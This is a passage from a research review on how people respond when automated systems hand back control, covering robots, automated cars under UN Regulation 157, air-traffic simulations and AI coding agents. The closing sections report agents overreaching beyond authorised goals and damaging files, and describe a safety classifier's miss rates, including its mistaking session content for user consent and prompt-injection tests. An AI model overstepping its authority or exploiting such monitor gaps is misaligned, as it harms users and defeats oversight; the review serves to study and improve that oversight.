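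The robot can also ask the operator to take over. In the model, a request that the operator accepts makes the transfer certain but reduces the gain by a further amount, A. If A is 1 and D is 4, the request gains 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. The tired operator's own attempt would lose 1.2 on average, so the robot should ask. The alert operator's own attempt would gain 1.2 on average, so the robot does slightly better to leave the decision to them.

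In this model, the robot cannot take control from a human without the human's agreement. That rule would have stopped the switcher from interrupting people in front of the hazard sign. It would also have stopped the Toulouse robot from heading home while its operator was steering, however low the battery was. Banik and Hovakimyan tested their model on controlling a quadcopter's altitude and left measuring p in real operators to future work.

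### When did operators help a team of search robots?

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined how much an operator adds to a robot's performance, which comparisons of switching methods do not show. It covered 16 search-and-rescue missions modelled on a robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The researchers analysed four cave missions afterwards and ran twelve controlled 30-minute missions on outdoor courses.

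Two expert operators, who had each completed about 100 runs, worked with three or four tracked and four-legged robots. Each course contained 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a dummy survivor. In half the missions, the operator could set priorities, give the robots waypoints or drive them by hand. In the other half, the robots explored without direction, and the operator only checked the objects they reported.

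| Course | Operator | Objects found with operator | Objects found by robots alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |

Robinson and colleagues report totals of 90 out of 96 with an operator and 81 without. The individual results for the robots alone add up to 79, and the other two seem to be objects that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes.

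Three of the six pairs tied, and one pair accounts for seven of the eleven objects by which the totals differ. In that pair, the robots working alone had trouble with a narrow gap. One got past it but then stopped because the software had not generated another task for it. The operator, who was not allowed to intervene, thought a little remote driving or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. In their other run on the same course, the robots working alone found 14 objects, so an operator's value can depend heavily on whether the robots happen to get stuck.

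Teams with an operator also did better on the other performance measures. Their robots covered 17,714 square metres, compared with 15,937 for the robots alone, and made their first find after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds. Safety staff stopped or rescued robots twice in the missions with an operator and three times in the missions without one, too few times to compare.

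Operators achieved this with only about two minutes of hands-on driving per mission. For 70 per cent of the time, the robots drove themselves under the operator's general direction. This may be why there was no conflict for control like the one Chiou and colleagues described. An operator who wanted a robot to go somewhere else could give it a new destination, and both would then be working towards the same goal.

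However, operators handled the robots' reports more slowly when they also directed the robots. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a robot's report of an object and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds when they only had to check reports. The order of the missions may explain part of the difference, since each operator directed the robots first and then watched them search the same course for the same objects. Operators also rated the missions they directed as more demanding and as taking more effort.

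The interviews help explain when intervening was worthwhile. Operators described helping when a robot was caught on an obstacle, when time was running out, or when they could see an area the robots were leaving unexplored. They could help less when the robots were already making progress. On the third course, the robots working alone found their sixteenth object after 25 minutes 34 seconds, while the second operator's team needed 29 minutes 23 seconds. One operator also recalled an earlier cave mission in which operators took over because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, then rolled the robots over and damaged them.

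Some interventions had little to do with what the robots needed. One operator said he had wanted to intervene more because he was in a worse mood than the day before. Steering one robot by hand meant neglecting the rest of the team. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and expected to intervene less often.

### How far does this apply to an emergency return?

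For navigation, these studies support letting the operator choose between steering and delegating. On the real robot, that choice increased speed and reduced workload compared with steering alone. The evidence for software that takes control back is weaker. Such software did well in a simulation, though practice may explain much of the gain, and it showed no clear benefit over the operator's own switching in the more realistic trial. The hierarchical controller reduced collisions compared with the old switcher, but Panagopoulos and colleagues did not compare it with letting only the operator switch.

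This finding needs care when applied to fallbacks, because the switcher is meant to finish the task sooner, while a return to base gives up the task to save the robot. Judged by completion time, every return the operator accepts is a failure. A fair comparison would also count the robots lost when operators refuse a return, but none of these experiments put a robot at that risk. Robinson and colleagues' robots did return on their own when their batteries ran low, but the comparison of missions does not isolate how operators responded.

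A battery return should also be less prone to the mistake that caused the conflict for control. The switcher had to infer from the robot's speed that something was wrong, and it misclassified reading a sign as driving badly. Whether the battery is low doesn't depend on what the operator is trying to do, so an accurate reading avoids that mistake. But the operator may still want to read the sign first, so there can still be conflict over whether the robot should go home.

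Habit is the risk that carries over most directly. An operator who has spent a mission reversing unnecessary takeovers, usually with good reason and losing a few seconds, may reverse a genuine low-battery return in the same way. Researchers could test this by simulating a battery fault at the end of a mission and comparing operators who had met many unnecessary takeovers with others who had met none.

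## How do drivers respond when an automated car hands control back?

Unlike a robot that turns back on its own, an automated car that reaches the limit of what it can handle needs a driver to take over, often within seconds, and the driver may be in the middle of a film or a message. In conditionally automated driving, the car does all the driving on certain roads and the driver may do something else, but must resume driving when the car issues a take-over request. Researchers have measured in detail how quickly drivers do this, but they know much less about drivers who understand the request and would rather finish what they are doing.

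### From the request to steady driving

After a take-over request, the driver has to notice it, stop any other task, look at the road, decide what to do and act. These steps can overlap. For example, a driver may grip the wheel while still looking at a phone. The driver then has to steady the car. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) divides the whole process into reaction, control and recovery.

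Take-over time covers only part of this sequence, from the request to the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about what counts as the start. Some use the moment when the driver's hands reach the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) use the first conscious input, usually a turn of the wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. They chose it partly because the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes from one situation to another. This suggests that gripping the wheel is a reflex and does not show that drivers have understood what is ahead.

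Drivers can take hold of the wheel several seconds before they bring the car back to a safe position. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers received the takeover request after the car had drifted 1.5 metres off its line. Those with no other task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to reach a safe position. Those with another activity took between 1.9 and 2.6 seconds to grip the wheel, and reached a safe position after 4.7 seconds if they had been watching videos and 5.0 seconds if they had been reading news. The car drifted about equally far in all cases, so the other activity mainly delayed the recovery.

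In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to press a button to take over and another 3.9 seconds to regain control. The time to press the button ranged from about 2 to 5.6 seconds, but the time to regain control afterward ranged from almost nothing to 21.2 seconds, so pressing the button quickly did not guarantee a quick recovery. The two averages add up to 7 seconds, which is as long as many experiments allow for the entire take-over.

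### Fast take-overs and good ones

For years the broadest evidence on take-over time was a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies. Liang and colleagues cite an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases in the literature, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These figures probably come from that meta-analysis.

Liang and colleagues also calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Counting the four manufacturers equally would give an average of at least 1.40 seconds, so the calculation must have given more weight to manufacturers with more take-overs, and most of those take-overs must have been fast. Liang and colleagues warn that times measured in real cars can differ substantially from those measured in simulators, where much of the research takes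 place.

Most drivers respond in fairly close to the average time, but a minority take far longer, so a car that allows only the average time will leave some drivers unready. The *time budget* is the time between the take-over request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues divide it into the take-over time and a buffer for everything the driver has to do afterwards. In the studies they compared, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a take-over time of 2.65 seconds.

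Drivers generally respond faster in urgent situations, but having little time to take over can make them overreact and drive worse. A fast take-over may therefore be a sign that the request came too late. The quality of a take-over is also hard to judge, because researchers use dozens of indicators and have no agreed standard. Hard braking, for example, can keep a car further from a collision but still be an uncomfortable, unnatural way to take over.

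Giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point. Experiments often allow 7 seconds, although some researchers found that this left drivers with poor awareness of the situation. Older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. But Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They describe the relation as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve with more time and then get worse. This is a qualitative summary of the literature and does not identify the best amount of time for a particular driver.

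Responses to planned requests should be judged by a different standard from responses to urgent ones. Some requests can be predicted at the start of a journey, such as one at a motorway exit, while others come without warning, such as when a load falls from a lorry. A driver who spends 20 seconds finishing a message before taking over has arguably done nothing wrong if the exit is still a minute away, but the same delay could be fatal if there is a load on the road ahead. Take-over time should therefore be compared with the time the driver had left, because on its own it would make both drivers look equally slow.

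### Finishing the message first

Doing another task tends to lengthen take-over time, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, and people differ even when they are doing the same task. A delay may be deliberate persistence, where the driver understands the situation but decides to finish a game first. The driver may instead have missed the request because of attentional tunnelling, or noticed it at once but needed time to work out what was happening on the road.

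To isolate that choice, an experiment would have to vary what drivers gain by continuing while keeping the task the same. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* comes close to this. In the study, 32 people played Tetris on a smartphone during automated driving. The researchers scored them 60 per cent on the take-over and 40 per cent on the game, and the top three won 100, 75 and 50 yuan. However, to control for motivation, the researchers gave everyone the same incentives. The prizes were also small, averaging about 7 yuan per participant.

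Reversing the weights for half the participants would show whether people keep playing longer when the game matters more. Researchers could also let only some participants pause the game without losing points, to test whether drivers delay because they want to keep playing or because they would lose points by stopping. They would still need eye-tracking and an interview to identify drivers who had missed the request.

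Comparing different tasks is less informative. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* compares an entertainment task, watching videos and answering questions about them, with a work task, reading news and sending messages on WeChat. A driver may care more about a message than a video, but typing also keeps the hands busy. The takeover request comes only five seconds before the critical point, so drivers have little time to decide whether to finish what they are doing.

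The conflict can also begin after the request, for instance when the phone rings just as the driver is about to take over. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* studied such interruptions in a laboratory. Informative signals helped people take over even when another task interrupted them, though less than without the interruption. People coped better with practice. The researchers recommend muting incoming calls during a request, which seems sensible, but they say the findings still need to be confirmed in real driving.

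*Highly automated driving*, a study of drivers' individual abilities, found that good working memory was the most important predictor of a successful take-over. Drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response, were more likely to collide. One possible explanation is that a take-over requires drivers to act quickly, so caution about acting is a disadvantage. These findings give some reason to doubt that a lack of self-control explains why some drivers cannot put something down.

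None of these experiments counted the drivers who understood a request and chose to wait, so they don't show how common this is. An experiment with a long, clearly announced deadline would be a good way to find out. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, people were allowed to sleep during the journey in a simulated car. The car then raised the backrest and announced that the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. A warning tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five, before the car came to a stop. An awake driver given the same announcement could choose to spend some of those 30 seconds finishing a message.

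### What the car does when nobody responds

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what must happen when a driver ignores a request. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 kilometres per hour on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation first took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. Under the version that took effect in January 2023, an ordinary request proceeds as follows:

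| Time since the request | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops any film or game on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning, including a vibration or brief braking that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, turning on the hazard lights and slowing to a stop |
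| Once stopped | Switches the automation off and stays where it is until the driver moves it |

After a severe failure of the car or its automation, the minimum-risk manoeuvre may start immediately. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car that waits 10 seconds before braking travels about 360 metres, then needs another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At that speed, the driver needs at least 19 seconds' notice, much more than the 5 or 7 seconds common in experiments.

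Ignoring the request also has different consequences. In experiments, the time budget often ends at an obstacle. A car approved under this regulation must keep driving during the request and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent, so it should usually come to a stop if the driver does nothing. Stopping can still be dangerous on a motorway. The car must stop where the risk is lowest, but this may be in its own lane if it cannot safely reach the hard shoulder.

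When an automated car asks the driver to take over, it may switch off the automation once the driver takes hold of the wheel, but only if the driver also appears attentive, for example by looking mainly at the road ahead. A driver can also take over by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. The off switch must be protected against accidental use, for example by requiring a double press, whereas a single press cancels the return of the DJI drone described earlier.

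The attentiveness check is better than detecting hands alone, but the Toulouse experiment showed that people can look at the relevant information without understanding it. The rule about screens applies only to the car's own displays, so a driver can still play a game on a phone.

The driver cannot always override the car either, because it may weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. Yet the regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system at any time. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" there, according to *UN R157* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

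After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, the driver cannot reactivate the automation until the engine, or its electric equivalent, has been restarted, even if the driver interrupted the manoeuvre by taking over. A driver who responds before the manoeuvre begins can switch the automation on again as soon as the conditions for using it are met. The rule therefore gives drivers a reason to respond to a takeover request before it runs out, but it does not stop them from taking over briefly and immediately handing control back. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records that a supplement adopted in 2025 revised the terms for the system's status after an engine start, so the wording that governs restarts may have changed since the 2023 version.

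The rules around Regulation No. 157 are also changing. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Countries have six months to object to new UN vehicle regulations, and enough objections would block them (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken*, 2026). The new regulations therefore cannot apply before late December. A further proposal would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation No. 157 if they are approved under the new rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2026). Related amendments cover vehicles without manual controls, which may have no driver to take back control.

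### Why drivers and cars end automation

A request from the car is only one way automated driving ends. Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. Both systems are partial automation, so the driver must supervise constantly. The framework treats the driver and the car as two parties that assess each other, either of which can end automated driving.

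Drivers often switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, for example in heavy traffic or at a difficult junction. Some were in a hurry, frustrated or wanted to drive for fun. Others were reacting to people around them, such as nervous passengers or drivers behind who were angered by the car's hesitation. One woman turned the system off near a pedestrian because she feared the car would make an embarrassing turn. The car ended automation when it detected an inattentive driver or excessive speed, or when it couldn't handle bad weather or missing lane markings.

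Some of the drivers' interventions were probably unnecessary. Drivers who take over early can't find out whether the car would have handled the situation, so their experience may reinforce unwarranted distrust. By contrast, a drone pilot who repeatedly cancels the fallback without harm learns that it is oversensitive.

Drivers sometimes could not tell why the car was handing back control. One driver heard the car beep and signal him to take over, and he drove for 30 seconds without knowing what to look out for. Another said that the car sometimes required an immediate take-over on an empty motorway at night for no apparent reason.

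In the framework's loop, drivers switch the automation on again, and their next experience affects how they judge it. One driver described turning it off at a large intersection, handling "the difficult spot" manually, and then re-engaging it. That is reasonable, but re-engaging straight after an unexplained handback would be much riskier, because whatever caused the handback may still be there. Others waited far longer, including one driver who did not use the system for about a month after the car braked suddenly on a motorway in perfect weather.

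A lockout can also stop drivers from quickly turning automation back on. One driver exceeded the system's speed limit while overtaking a lorry, which ended automation, and he could not use it again until he had stopped and restarted the car. He described this as being "in jail".

The interviews show the range of reasons better than they show how common each one is. Nordhoff counted pairs of key terms that occurred close together in the transcripts, so the totals are not numbers of people. Embarrassment, for example, has a count of only two, although each category needed mentions from at least five respondents. The participants were volunteers from online Tesla communities, 91 per cent of them men, and Nordhoff did not check what they said against data from their cars.

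### When automation fails without a request

Sometimes the automation leaves something undone, and the operator has to notice. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied this in an air-traffic-control simulation with 204 students. The students had to accept aircraft into a sector, hand them off at the other side, and keep any two from coming too close. After practising by hand, each student worked through three 30-minute scenarios with one of two kinds of automation.

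The lower degree of automation highlighted all aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. The students had to decide which pairs would come too close and then change the altitude of one aircraft. The higher degree identified and resolved the conflicts by itself. Both degrees handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the other six. When the automation missed a conflict, the display still showed it as active, so the students had to find the problem without an alert.

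The two groups resolved similar proportions of the missed conflicts, but students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average. This fits a pattern that Griffiths and colleagues call the *Lumberjack effect*, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less prepared when it fails. In this experiment, the difference in workload between the groups was not statistically significant.

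Students with less automation had to examine converging aircraft throughout, which probably helped them spot a pair the software had not highlighted. They also intervened more often when there was no conflict, so they may have been faster partly because they were more willing to act on suspicion. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not directly test whether the slower group had lost track of the traffic.

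Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers used the ratings before each failure to predict what the student would do. With both groups combined, these states predicted whether students resolved a missed conflict:

| State before the failure | Change in the odds of resolving the conflict |
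| --- | --- |
| Workload one point above the student's own average | 1.75 times lower |
| Fatigue one point above the student's own average | 1.40 times lower |
| Average fatigue one point above the other students' | 1.13 times lower |
| Trust one point above the student's own average | 1.36 times higher |

By these odds, a student who normally resolves 80 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 70 per cent when workload is one point higher than usual, and about 84 per cent when trust is one point higher. None of the four states predicted response time in the combined results.

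The effect of trust is surprising, since one might expect operators who trust automation more to check it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation will and won't work. The effect appeared clearly only with the lower degree of automation. In their earlier study of the higher degree, students whose trust had risen responded more slowly, but this experiment did not reproduce that result or an earlier finding about fatigue.

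Such inconsistent results are a weak basis for a system that adjusts itself to the operator's state. The combined analysis also tested 24 relationships between states and performance and found four that were significant, when about one would be expected by chance. The evidence is strongest for workload, because an increase above a student's own average predicted more missed conflicts with both kinds of automation. But the participants were students, and experienced controllers may respond differently.

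## What do people do when an AI agent stops and hands back a decision?

When an automated car hands back control, its driver may have only seconds to respond. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, can usually wait as long as the person likes. But its work stops in the meantime, and its requests can be frequent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

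### Permission, questions and dead ends

An agent can hand back a decision by asking permission for an action, asking a question about the task, or reporting that it cannot go on.

| What the agent does | What the person must judge | What refusing costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks permission, for example to run a command | Whether the action is safe and belongs to the task | Often only a short delay while the agent looks for another way |
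| Asks a question about the task | What they want | The agent has to guess or wait |
| Reports that it cannot go on, for example because it lacks a password | Whether to supply what is missing, do the step themselves or give up | The task stays unfinished |

A person can approve a permission request without thinking, and the work continues at once, but judging the request requires predicting what a command will do. A question about the task, such as which of two designs to build, is harder to answer by reflex because it can't be answered with "yes".

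Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The person who set the task is well placed to judge a plan for it. But the gap does not prove that people read plans more carefully, because plans may be wrong more often than single actions are dangerous.

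Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists the most common reasons why Claude Code stops to consult its user. In about half of the stops, it asked about the task, either offering a choice between approaches (35 per cent) or clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent). In about a third, it needed test results and other diagnostic information (21 per cent) or missing passwords and access (12 per cent). In another 11 per cent, it asked for confirmation before acting. These figures seem to cover stops that the model itself starts, not the permission prompts that the software issues by default.

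### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The same study, from February 2026, is the largest published account of how people supervise agents. Anthropic drew on Claude Code sessions, which it can follow from start to finish, and on nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers built on its models. The researchers used a model to classify the material because privacy rules barred them from reading it themselves.

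People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent proceed without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

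The two rates therefore have different units. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the second as a share of work steps, but it is a share of turns, and a turn contains many steps. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 sessions, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and a typical session had about four turns. At that average, nine interruptions per hundred turns is roughly one per hundred actions. If turns were independent, someone who interrupts 9 per cent of them would interrupt at least once in about 31 per cent of four-turn sessions, compared with 19 per cent for someone who interrupts 5 per cent.

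Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that because manual approval was the default, some of the change could simply be people adjusting their settings.

Selection is another possible explanation. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged almost five a day. These users may have been unusual from the start. The two curves also don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the same ones who interrupt.

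Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People can evidently gain experience with an agent without stepping in more often, at least if the agent is also improving.

Accounts of Anthropic's study use different comparisons to describe how often the agent stops to ask. The Decoder reports that it asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest ones, while Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* compares its questions with human interruptions. Anthropic compares complex tasks with simple ones in the study's main text, but says in the summary that the agent asks more than twice as often as humans interrupt it. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*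 reproduces that summary on a professional forum.

The two claims are compatible. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked for clarification in 16.4 per cent of turns and humans interrupted in 7.1 per cent, a ratio of 2.3. These figures seem to come from Anthropic's chart. The other comparison also holds if the agent asked in fewer than 8.2 per cent of turns on the simplest tasks. Neither ratio measures whether the questions were useful, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily.

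### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A record of clicks shows little about how carefully someone read a request. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Code and actions need separate checks because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

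Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 65 of the other 97 (67 per cent). The difference was not significant, so how carefully developers review code is apparently a poor guide to how carefully they review actions.

The 61 per cent is a share of developers, not of requests, and it includes anyone who often skipped close review for at least one of the survey's seven types of action. Among all respondents, the share who often skipped it ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet or outside services. If each person's answers for the seven types had been unrelated, about 81 per cent would have often skipped close review for at least one type, even at a rate of 21 per cent for every type. The actual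 figure for all respondents was 64 per cent, so the habit seems to be concentrated in some developers, who skip close review for several types.

Developers who knew of the risks were more likely to skip close review. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

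Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four types of action, including destructive commands, without close checks. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, though careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

Answers like these can show which habits people recognise in themselves and whether those habits go together, but not how long anybody looked at a request, whether the action was dangerous, or which habit led to which. Respondents may also disagree about what counts as close review, and skipping it can be sensible for a familiar command. If people prefer to appear careful, the true figure is higher than 61 per cent. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because respondents finished suspiciously fast, and do not claim that the remaining sample represents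 developers in general.

### How approval fatigue develops

People who answer many permission requests tend to review each one less carefully. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 21 per cent said they approved requests by default. Still, 48 per cent believed they read requests carefully.

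High approval rates do not prove fatigue, though they are often taken as proof. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and the company's August figure was 97 per cent. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9 per cent of requests. A better test is to show people a request they ought to refuse and see whether they approve it.

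In a study Anthropic paid for, a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue would produce a decline like that, although the testers who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early. Fatigue does not explain why about 83 per cent approved the command near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving commands from their daily work. The code was also not their own, so they had little to lose, like the pilots in the *GHOST* simulator. The vendor recorded only whether they approved, so the result combines people who missed the danger with any who noticed it and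 approved the command anyway because it was a test.

Prompts can also give too little information for even a fresh reader to judge the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information, so at least six involved both. A request to run a script looks routine whatever the script contains. Because the analysis covers only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often people approve such requests without harm.

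People can understand a request easily and still approve too much. In Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's stated goals, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. Salerno and colleagues report that a human explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. The likely reason is that the actions looked helpful and people did not ask themselves whether they had authorised them. Fatigue is an unlikely reason, since there were so few actions in a day.

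The participants who set their own rules in advance blocked less overreach than those who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. They had set most of their rules to "ask", which left the decision until a request came up.

### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic introduced auto mode in 2026 in response to approval fatigue. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides on most actions that would otherwise need a person's approval. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps on those three plans.

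The agent can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a classifier check, since version control makes the edits easy to review. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to the classifier first. The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive rationalisation cannot affect its decision.

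When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This makes handbacks rarer, but those that remain come after repeated blocks, perhaps when the user has not looked at the session for an hour. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' air-traffic simulation took longer to resolve missed conflicts when the automation had been doing more of the work, and Claude Code users could slow down in the same way. Anthropic's published tests do not measure how well people handle these late handbacks.

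The tests do give several error rates for the classifier:

| Test | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions from staff sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions beyond what staff had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks from Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | Not stated | Missed 7% |

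The 17 per cent is probably the most relevant to everyday use, because it was measured on real mistakes by an agent trying to help. It comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Anthropic called the rate a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who check every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

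The tester study also gives some idea of how much a person would add to the classifier. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and allowed 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked. The classifier and a tester together would therefore have missed 110 commands and caught 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. People this inattentive add little protection because they are worst at catching the commands the classifier misses.

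Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. Users also chose between manual approval and auto mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

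All of these figures, including those from tests by outside firms, come from the company that sells the product. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constantly asking for confirmation does not produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He worries more about prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts in a commissioned test succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

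That test also provides little evidence about the classifier itself. Even without auto mode, only 0.09 per cent of the attacks on average worked against Anthropic's latest models, so the classifier could hardly lower the rate.

Michael and Roesner's review, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), raises a different objection, that commercial agents often make people choose between repeated prompts and an AI reviewer they have little or no control over. Anthropic lets users change which actions its classifier blocks and which services it trusts, but the rest of the classifier's instructions are fixed.

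### Agents that learn when to ask

An agent could instead adjust how often it asks to suit each person. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software engineers, in which 11 wanted the agent to check in at important milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected came up. The paper's experimental coding agent, also called Hedwig, learns from its user's earlier approvals, refusals and corrections. It scores each proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the user has refused similar ones. Depending on the score, it goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a brief notice, or asks.

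Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 operations, using an invented decision history for a cautious developer. Another AI model classified four of the operations as needing a check-in. Hedwig checked in on all four and on two others. Claude Code, which had the same preferences as written rules, checked in on two of the four and no others. With the history of a permissive developer, for whom no check-in was necessary, Hedwig still checked in four times. No real users took part, so the test does not show whether people would have paid attention to the extra check-ins.

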